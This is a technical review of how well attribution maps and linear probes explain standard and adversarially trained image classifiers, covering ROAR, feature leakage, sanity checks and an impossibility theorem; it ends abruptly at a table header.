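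Filling the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10, and neither did changing the learning rate and other training settings. Kim, Seo and Jeon compared standard and robust networks with ROAR in 2019, but Shah and colleagues report a much larger gap between the two.

DiffROAR is less biased towards blurry maps than ROAR. Blurring a random map groups its top and bottom pixels into equally large patches, so the score should still be about zero. In a real map, the two sets can have different shapes. A standard network might score below zero partly because its low-ranked pixels are spread more evenly over the image, and scattered pixels preserve more information than the same number clustered together. This would not explain the positive scores of robust networks, since their top-ranked pixels probably cluster too. The positive result for robust networks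 is therefore more secure than the negative result for standard ResNets.

### Information in the pixels and use by the network

Like the retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, ROAR and DiffROAR are limited because they measure the information in the pixels, not how the original network uses it. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes only by the blue sky around them. A faithful map would rank the sky pixels highest and the aeroplane pixels lowest, but a new network could learn more from the aeroplane. DiffROAR would therefore give a negative score to a map that correctly showed what the network used, and a good score to one that wrongly outlined the aeroplane.

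The same problem affects an example that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining. Each data point has 16 inputs:

$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0$$

The signal z determines the label, but only four of the 16 inputs contain it, because a has only four non-zero entries. All 16 contain the disturbance η, which is about ten times as strong, and ε is a little extra noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack the signal. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it stayed constant until all 12 were gone. They consider the retrained result correct because those 12 inputs contain no information about the label.

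However, the original model does use those 12 inputs. The formula implies that their least-squares weights are not zero, because the model uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four inputs that contain the signal. Removing the 12 inputs without retraining disrupts this subtraction, so the fall in accuracy reflects a real dependence. A retrained model can instead cancel the disturbance using only the other four. Retraining therefore correctly shows that those four contain enough information for the task, but wrongly suggests that the original model does not use the other 12.

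Both papers acknowledge part of this. Hooker and colleagues note that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the map, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. Shah and colleagues assume that the original and retrained networks learn the same features, and cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to do so. That assumption is harder to defend for a robust network. DiffROAR is based on the highest accuracy any network of that architecture can reach on the clean masked images, and a network may reach that accuracy using features the robust network didn't learn.

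Redundant pixels also limit what scoring a pixel ranking can show. If every pixel is positive for one class and negative for the other, any single pixel identifies the class, so all rankings score the same.

Shah and colleagues also computed DiffROAR without retraining, by testing the original networks on the masked images. The pattern was similar for ResNets, with negative scores for standard networks and positive scores for robust ones. But among fully connected networks, both standard and robust ones scored above zero. The standard network trained on Fashion-MNIST may therefore use the pixels its gradient highlights, even though a new network can learn just as well from other pixels. The difference may also arise because the original networks were not trained on masked images.

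### A digit and an uninformative block

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels matter. Each image has two blocks of 28×28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which looks the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

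Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so they were relying on the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks (a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network) highlighted both the digit and the uninformative block. After ℓ2 adversarial training, the gradients of the same architectures highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

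Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the lower block. These networks' accuracy fell to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, so they had learned to use only the top block. A network trained on both arrangements has to detect a digit in either place, and its gradient shows where adding a faint trace of a digit would change the score.

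This is a limited objection to the gradient. Drawing a faint "1" over the square may well change the standard network's score, and if so, the gradient is correct about the effect of small changes. It misleads readers who treat the map as a list of the pixels that led to the prediction, because they would conclude that the square was evidence for it.

Leakage also occurs with methods other than plain gradients. On the standard networks, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two other gradient-based methods marked both blocks, as did occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and records how the score changes. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its result suggests that covering part of the square does change the score a little, even though erasing the whole square rarely changes the predicted class. On the robust networks, nearly all of these methods marked only the digit. The exception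 was layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer) on the ResNet-18.

### One signal in five possible positions

Shah and colleagues simplified the dataset so that they could analyse leakage mathematically. Each example is ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random with equal probability, is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are zero.

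An extremely wide network with one hidden layer can provably reach a solution whose gradient has the same size in all five positions and is zero in the other five. This solution is a maximum-margin classifier, which means that it keeps its least certain example as far from the decision boundary as the size of its weights allows. Earlier work shows that training leads to such a classifier if the training converges. In experiments with 10,000 hidden units, a standard network spread its gradient equally over the five positions, while the gradient of a network adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position in use. Both networks classified every example correctly.

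The standard solution is very simple. On inputs like these, the formula in the proof reduces to a multiple of the sum of the first five numbers:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

Suppose the signal is +1 in position 3. The gradient is correctly 1 in all five positions, because adding 0.1 to any of them raises the score by 0.1. Gradient times input is correctly 1 in position 3 and 0 everywhere else, because the signal in position 3 contributes the whole score. The gradient fails only if reliance means which part of this input produced the score, rather than how the score would respond to small changes.

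Multiplying the gradient by the input works here because the unused positions contain zeros. In BlockMNIST, the lines of the square are bright pixels, so the multiplication doesn't remove their gradients.

For the robust network, Shah and colleagues conjecture a solution in which each position has a threshold. Rescaled so that a clean signal scores 1, it is

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{3|x_i|-1}{2}\Big)$$

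A number smaller than 1/3 in absolute value has no effect, so the gradient is zero at every empty position. The following scores come directly from the two formulas.

| Input | Sum, f | Thresholds, g |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in position 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal removed from position 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 added in position 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| −1 placed in position 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five positions lowered by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

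In the last row, the attack flips the classification based on the sum but not the one based on thresholds, which block small changes much as they do in Allen-Zhu and Li's model. Adversarial training has changed the function, and the gradient correctly shows that small changes in empty positions no longer affect the output.

The two functions respond in the same way when a signal is removed or an opposite one appears. With −1 in position 1, both scores fall to zero, so both networks depend on that position not containing an opposing signal. The robust network's gradient does not show this dependence. Its map locates the signal better than the other network's map does, but is worse at showing what else could change the answer.

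The analysis of the robust case is less complete than that of the standard one. Shah and colleagues state their conjecture for budgets close to 0.5, and it has no proof. In the ten-number example, the formula gives the wrong class for budgets above 0.4, so it can't be the exact solution for those budgets. At 0.35, the budget in the experiment, it classifies every attacked input correctly and matches the gradients they observed.

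### Nine attribution methods on ImageNet networks

Nourelahi and colleagues compared attribution maps on a larger scale, applying nine attribution methods to standard and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures. Three of the methods use gradients with respect to the pixels: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Two more, CAM and Grad-CAM, combine the channels of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. The other four, RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation, alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

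Besides deletion and insertion, the team used two tests of location. In the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. In the box test, a box computed from the map must overlap the person's box, and the overlap must be more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A blob in the middle of the picture passes the box test for about 52% of ordinary ImageNet images, so the team excluded images in which the object's box fills more than half of the picture. The results below are for ResNet-50, on 2,000 images that both versions classify correctly.

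| Method | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Box test, standard | Box test, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.50% | 86.15% | 36.45% | 54.05% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30% | 86.65% | 40.55% | 51.35% |
| SHAP | 74.05% | 87.35% | 36.25% | 52.15% |
| CAM | 92.00% | 91.95% | 65.80% | 67.10% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95% | 91.95% | 66.10% | 67.15% |
| RISE | 93.20% | 92.05% | 52.60% | 65.75% |
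| LIME | 81.05% | 78.80% | 45.50% | 46.95% |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70% | 63.95% | 33.45% | 30.85% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25% | 90.15% | 58.00% | 57.90% |

The paper concludes that adversarial training improves gradient-based maps but not the others. This fairly summarizes the averages, with two exceptions. In AlexNet, the robust network's Integrated Gradients maps passed the box test less often than the standard network's (36.70% against 43.90%), as did its SHAP maps. RISE uses no gradients, but its maps passed the box test more often for the robust network in all five architectures. The team chose RISE's mask size separately for each network and used different sizes for the robust ones, which may account for part of this gain.

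The benefit of adversarial training also depends on which attribution method would be used without it. Plain gradients on the robust ResNet-50 locate the object less often than Grad-CAM does on the standard one (86.15% against 91.95%), so someone who only wants to locate the object doesn't need a robust network. Two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images fell between the standard and robust networks, scoring 75.60% and 73.15% in the pointing game with plain gradients. Their accuracy on clean images was about 77%.

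Both location tests depend on the assumption that the network uses the object. Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2-trained networks lose more accuracy than standard ones when the background changes, and the robust networks here were also ℓ2-trained. A faithful map of such a network should sometimes mark the background, but the pointing game would count this as an error. The rise from 64.50% to 86.15% therefore shows that the gradient's peak falls on the object more often, but not that the network relies on the object more.

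Robust networks' maps had better deletion scores than those of their standard counterparts with every method and architecture, but worse insertion scores. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to differences in confidence. On these images, the standard ResNet-50 gives its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. A curve that never rises above 0.56 has less area under it, whatever order the pixels are deleted or inserted in. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the team advises against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

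Dividing each score by the network's average confidence gives a rough correction. The table shows the corrected scores for three methods on ResNet-50, with the original scores in brackets.

| Method | Deletion, standard | Deletion, robust | Insertion, standard | Insertion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.14 (0.125) | 0.14 (0.078) | 0.66 (0.585) | 0.89 (0.500) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 (0.086) | 0.08 (0.045) | 0.71 (0.630) | 0.95 (0.530) |
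| Grad-CAM | 0.13 (0.115) | 0.10 (0.056) | 0.90 (0.800) | 0.83 (0.466) |

The correction removes the robust network's advantage in deletion with plain gradients. In insertion, the robust network's gradient-based maps go from worse than the standard network's to clearly better, but its Grad-CAM maps remain slightly worse. This agrees with the location tests. The correction uses averages over all images, whereas a proper one would rescale each image's curve separately. It also doesn't solve the original problem, which is that standard and robust networks may react differently to the unnatural images that both tests create.

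## What an attribution map cannot establish

Even when an attribution map ranks the right pixels highest, it does not show what the network does with them. Other problems come from the score being differentiated, the attribution method and the baseline. Adversarial training solves few of these problems, because most do not depend on how the network was trained.

### Location and property

An attribution map has one number per pixel, so it can show where a network is sensitive but not which property of the image matters there. If a cat's outline and fur occupy the same pixels, high values over the cat could mean that the network relies on either one.

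Two simple classifiers illustrate this. Both use only the pixels of the cat. The first adds up their values, so its score depends on the overall brightness of the silhouette. The second adds them with alternating signs sᵢ = ±1, arranged like the squares of a chessboard, so its score depends on fine pattern:

$$f_1(x)=\sum_i x_i,\qquad f_2(x)=\sum_i s_i\,x_i$$

The absolute gradient is 1 at each of these pixels for both classifiers, so their maps are identical. But blurring the photograph hardly changes the first classifier's score and brings the second's close to zero. A signed map would distinguish the two classifiers, but Lunk and colleagues, for example, discard the signs when they draw their maps. In a deep network, the signed gradient mixes the effects of many properties, so it is much harder to interpret.

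Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, make a similar distinction for Grad-CAM. They consider it good at locating the object of the predicted class, but add that the object's location does not necessarily explain the classifier's output.

An attribution map has the same limit after adversarial training. The training can change which property a network uses, as the cue-conflict tests suggest, but the map still has only one number per pixel, which can't identify that property. A map that is brightest along the animal's edge is slight evidence that the network uses the outline, but the fur ends there too, so the network could be using its texture.

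### Same predictions, different maps

Two networks can give identical probabilities for every image and still have different maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding the same function g(x) to every raw class score z:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

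$$\nabla(z_c+g)=\nabla z_c+\nabla g$$

The softmax cancels g, but every raw-score map gains the gradient of g, which can have any pattern.

Lerma and Lucas modified VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, in a way that changed its Grad-CAM maps but not its probabilities. They summed all the activations in the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores then moved to the top-left corner. For one photograph, the map marked this corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze".

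Such a function can also arise without anyone deliberately adding it. If grass raises every class score by the same amount, it does not affect the prediction, but the map of the raw "cow" score still highlights the grass.

Differentiating the logarithm of the probability removes the problem:

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla z_j$$

The gradient of g appears once in each term and cancels, because the probabilities add up to one. In Lerma and Lucas's examples, the maps computed from probabilities did not change. However, the gradients of the probabilities shrink as the network becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99, the right-hand side is only 1% of the difference between the gradient for class c and the weighted average for the other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can then dominate the map. g also cancels in the difference between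 two raw scores, and the gradient of that difference doesn't shrink in this way.

Probability maps are still not unique if the predictions only have to be nearly the same. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a small, rapid ripple in the loss, like the earlier ripple in brightness, can greatly change the loss gradient.

Adversarial training does not correct a function g added to all the class scores, because the attack and the training loss depend only on the probabilities, which g does not change. A penalty on large weights could shrink g, but resistance to attacks does not require this. Adversarial training discourages large ripples, but a ripple that changes the loss by at most 0.001 raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, so removing it barely lowers that loss.

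Raw-score maps often look sensible despite this freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the raw scores partly reflect how typical an image is of each class. A gradient map for the cow score would then show which changes make the image more typical of a cow, including changes that don't help distinguish cows from horses.

To test this idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra objective, score matching, that made its raw scores describe the images better, and another had a penalty on large gradients. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the accuracy of a separate, ordinary ResNet. The ordinary ResNet kept more accuracy when the pixels were chosen with either network's gradients than with its own.

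A map computed from one network can therefore do well on a pixel-removal test for another. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has similar effects to score matching, but did not test this. If they are right, a robust network's cleaner map partly describes typical pictures of the class.

The way an image is stored can also change the map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks with identical outputs, one for digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and one for the same digits shifted to between −1 and 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give different maps, because multiplying by the input removes the black background from one map and the white strokes from the other. Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both networks if the baseline is a black image. Adversarial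 training does not prevent this problem, since the two networks respond identically to every attack.

### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

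Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, because these methods multiply by the image whatever the weights are. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

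*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A picture of a digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a random network and a trained one could both reasonably produce a map of it. The method would then not be at fault for producing similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map.

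In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop maps of the trained networks differed clearly from those of random networks. In the second task, the trained networks' maps highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, as plain gradients did.

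These results show that training can change Guided Backprop's maps, so the claim that the maps are independent of the model is too strong. The results do not make the maps informative for ordinary photographs where a random network gives nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

The dispute has continued. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomisation tests that start at the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs such a test only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a given task.

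The test assesses the attribution method, so adversarial training cannot fix a method that ignores the network's weights. It could even make the problem harder to notice, because people expect a robust network's map to show the object, and a method that multiplies by the image will show it regardless of the weights.

### Detecting a known spurious signal

A more direct test of a map is to train one network that uses a known signal and another that does not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. As the signal, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

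A network counted as "spurious", meaning that it relied on the signal, if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class linked to the signal. It counted as "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

The table shows the structural similarity between the maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. "Used" means that the network relied on the tag.

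| Method | Bone age, used | Bone age, not used | Knees, used | Knees, not used | Dogs, used | Dogs, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps usually resembled the ideal map more when the network used the tag, but the difference was often small. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored higher when the network did not use the tag. Guided Backprop scored highest whether or not the network used the tag.

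These scores don't show how often a map missed the tag or raised a false alarm. Blank areas may also account for part of the similarity, because the ideal map is blank except at the tag. Even so, a reader cannot safely conclude from a highlighted tag that the network uses it.

The maps were even less useful when the images did not contain the spurious signal. A person who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may inspect only untagged X-rays, where no map can highlight it. On such images, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop, so the maps did differ, but not in a way that would lead anyone to the tag.

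None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the images contained it. The paper calls blur a "non-visible" signal and says little more about why it was hard to detect. One likely reason is that blur is a property of the whole background rather than an object in it. If a map highlights the background, the reader can't tell whether the network used the background's content or its blur.

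The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating for spurious networks was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. Only participants who had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, clearly rejected these networks, with a median rating of 2.

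Adebayo and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training might reduce false alarms, since it stopped the gradient from highlighting an irrelevant block in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But it would probably not stop a network from using a high-contrast tag that the attacker's budget is too small to erase, and a map still could not reveal a tag that is missing from the image.

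### An impossibility theorem

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an image. Attribution methods that use a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, are meant to overcome this limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a network responds to images near a given one.

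The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

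The question must also concern changes to a feature within some interval around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that interval. The set of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this condition when the behaviour of interest is also piecewise linear.

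Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score depends on a feature in that interval. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting dependence, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each for the least favourable network in the set. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution provides no guaranteed improvement.

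An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. A complete method has to give it an attribution of f(1) − f(0), however the network's score f behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. In networks where f(1) = f(0), the score can rise, fall or stay flat over that interval, and the attribution is zero in all three cases. In another network, the score can be flat over the interval but have f(1) = f(0) + 5, which gives an attribution of 5. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

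The theorem still allows some uses of a baseline. In the earlier meadow example, Integrated Gradients correctly gave the effect of removing all the greenery. With several features, however, it can give the wrong effect for removing one of them. If the score is x₁x₂ and both values are 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 0.5, but removing either one lowers the score by 1.

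Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can identify a large region that matters.

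Making networks less sensitive through adversarial training is not enough to exempt them from the theorem, which Bilodeau and colleagues note still holds if every network in the set has a limited slope. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it does not show that Integrated Gradients is wrong about any particular robust network. Showing that the theorem does not apply to adversarially trained networks would require knowing something more specific about the functions that adversarial training produces.

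Some approaches still work. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the paper recommends defining the question precisely and running the network many times. To find out whether a feature matters, one can set it to n random values within a range δ and see whether the output moves. If the network's slope is at most L and the smallest effect of interest is ε, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

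$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, the paper estimates about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Checking all combinations of pixels in a photograph is therefore impossible, but a tester can treat the whole background as one feature and replace it several times.

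### Training networks to produce chosen maps

Some recent methods use attribution maps during training to control what a network relies on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add explanation terms to the adversarial objective:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

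The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises differences in predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM maps between a clean image and its attacked version. The third penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the region the network is supposed to use. The last regularises training by mixing images. The paper reports a 37% gain in accuracy under attack over competing methods, with 16% more training time.

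Stable maps are not enough for this purpose because a map can stay the same under attack and still highlight a misleading region, as Chao Chen and colleagues point out. The mask is meant to prevent this, but it constrains only the map, and a network may be able to match the mask while still using the background. In the last convolutional layer, a unit positioned over the cow also receives information from the surrounding grass. If that unit carries evidence about the grass, Grad-CAM will highlight the cow.

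Lerma and Lucas describe an earlier experiment in which Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) also added attribution maps to a network's training loss, but to make the maps misleading without reducing accuracy. Training on maps can therefore change them without a matching change in accuracy. A good match with the mask cannot rule out that the 2026 method produces misleading maps, though the earlier experiment doesn't show that it does.

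*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the network's responses. The method flags a feature as spurious if its LIME score is high but a reference ResNet-50 doesn't support it. It also flags features with large gradients or unstable LIME scores. Training then masks the flagged features, penalises the gradient at those positions and adds adversarial examples, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

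The reference network is a weak guide to which features are spurious, because standard ResNet-50s also use backgrounds and two networks can rely on the same spurious feature. Penalising the gradient also misses features whose effect has levelled off, such as the greenery in the lush meadow.

Both methods reward the network during training for producing a better map, so an improved map shows that the optimisation worked but is no longer independent evidence of what the network relies on. Changing the background and measuring the network's predictions would be better evidence, provided training did not use the same test.

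### Turning a map into a testable claim

Suppose the map of a cow photograph is bright over the meadow. "The network uses the grass" is too vague to test, but "smoothing away the texture of the grass lowers the probability of 'cow' more than the same smoothing elsewhere" is not. The following checks would test it:

1. Choose an edit that changes one property. Smoothing the meadow removes its texture, and recolouring it removes the green. Replacing it with sand changes both.
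2. Compute the map from the probability or from the difference between two class scores, so that anything shared by all the scores cancels. Then compute it again with random weights. If the meadow stays bright, the map may reflect the photograph more than the training.
3. Edit many photographs at several strengths and run the original network on them without retraining it.
4. Make the same edit to a region of similar size and shape that the map leaves dark. Both edits make the image look less natural, so the difference between their effects is the relevant measurement.
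5. Repeat the procedure on one network trained to use grass texture and another trained where that texture carries no information about the class. This shows how often the procedure misses a real dependence or reports a false one.
6. To test whether adversarial training changed the reliance, use the same edited photographs for the robust network, the standard network and an underfitted control. Report each fall relative to that network's original probability, since robust networks are usually less confident.

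## Reading hidden layers with probes and reconstructions

A probe can test a hidden layer for one named property at a time, such as texture, whereas an attribution map cannot separate an animal's outline from its fur. In reconstruction, an algorithm searches for an image that produces the same activations as a given photograph. Differences between the two images show what the layer fails to distinguish, so researchers don't have to name a property in advance.

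### Training and scoring a linear probe

Cue-conflict images are well suited to comparing the shape and texture information in two networks, because each image has a shape label and a separate texture label. For a standard and a robust ResNet-50, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze both networks, run every image through them and record the activations h of one layer.
2. Set some images aside for testing. Each object photograph appears with several textures, so keep all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could pass by memorising one particular cat. For texture labels, split by texture image instead.
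3. Rescale each activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training images.
4. Train one linear layer to predict the shape label, with probabilities softmax(Wh + b). With 2,048 activations and 16 categories, W has 32,768 weights.
5. Measure accuracy on the test images, where guessing gives 6.25%.
6. Repeat this for texture, for other layers and for a network with random weights.

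*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recommends the rescaling in step 3 because the spread of activations can differ greatly between layers, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. It also reports the variation across ten training runs of each probe. Testing on new images is essential because the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations per image, far more than the number of cue-conflict images, so a linear probe could fit even random labels for its training images.

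The accuracies in this table are invented to show how to read such a result.

| Layer | Standard, shape | Standard, texture | Robust, shape | Robust, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the network | 40% | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Last convolutional layer | 65% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| After pooling | 55% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

In this example, a probe reads shape more easily from the robust network and texture less easily. But its 50% accuracy on texture is still eight times the guessing rate, so the robust network would have kept a good deal of texture information. The table doesn't show which kind of information either network uses to choose a class.

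*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports this kind of test on standard networks. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, probes identified the texture of 80.9% of cue-conflict images and the shape of 66.2%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, probes identified shape more often than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Yet AlexNet's own answers matched the shape of only 19.3% of the images and the texture of 32.1%. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on cue-conflict images, while AlexNet was trained only on photographs. Even so, much of the shape information in AlexNet's layers clearly did not determine its answers.

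### What probes find in standard networks

Some of the information a probe finds in a trained network was there before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify one of these properties, then probed for all three. In an AlexNet with random weights, a probe on the last convolutional layer already identified colour perfectly. Training raised probe accuracy for the target property, unless it was already at its maximum, and lowered it for the other two, though it stayed above chance. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with both chance and its accuracy on an untrained network.

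Hermann and Lampinen also measured whether a network uses a feature separately from whether a probe can read it, in small networks that received 32 binary numbers instead of images. Half of the numbers encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard one that requires several layers. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the networks on data where the other no longer predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the easy feature whether or not it was useful, but they could read the hard one reliably only when the network used it. A successful probe is therefore very weak evidence that a network uses something as simple as colour, but probably better evidence that it uses a property that takes several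 layers to compute.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and how many encode texture. They measured how strongly each dimension's activation correlated between two images with the same shape but different textures, and between two with the same texture but different shapes. They estimated that 349 dimensions encode shape and 692 encode texture. After training on repainted images, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

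These estimates are more useful for comparing networks than as counts, because they come from a softmax over total correlation scores, whose outputs are never zero. For example, a modified ResNet-50 whose units each receive a patch only 9 pixels wide still scored 276 for shape, although it cannot detect an extended outline.

Islam and colleagues also trained a small read-out network on the frozen activations to mark which pixels belong to an object. They scored each predicted mask by the area it shares with the true mask, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. A standard ResNet-50 scored 79.8, close to the 82.2 of a network trained entirely for this task. The network trained on repainted images scored slightly lower, at 76.4, even though it classifies by shape much more often. On repainted test images, it scored higher than the standard network, at 60.3 compared with 45.7. A network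 that classifies by shape more often therefore doesn't necessarily have more shape information about ordinary photographs in its layers.

### Transfer from robust networks

Most of this probing evidence comes from standard networks, and there seem to be few direct comparisons with robust ones. The largest is the transfer experiment by Salman and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on the last activations of frozen ImageNet networks. The robust networks led by 14 points on CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets with the biggest differences. The table shows some of the other datasets.

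| New task | Robust | Standard |
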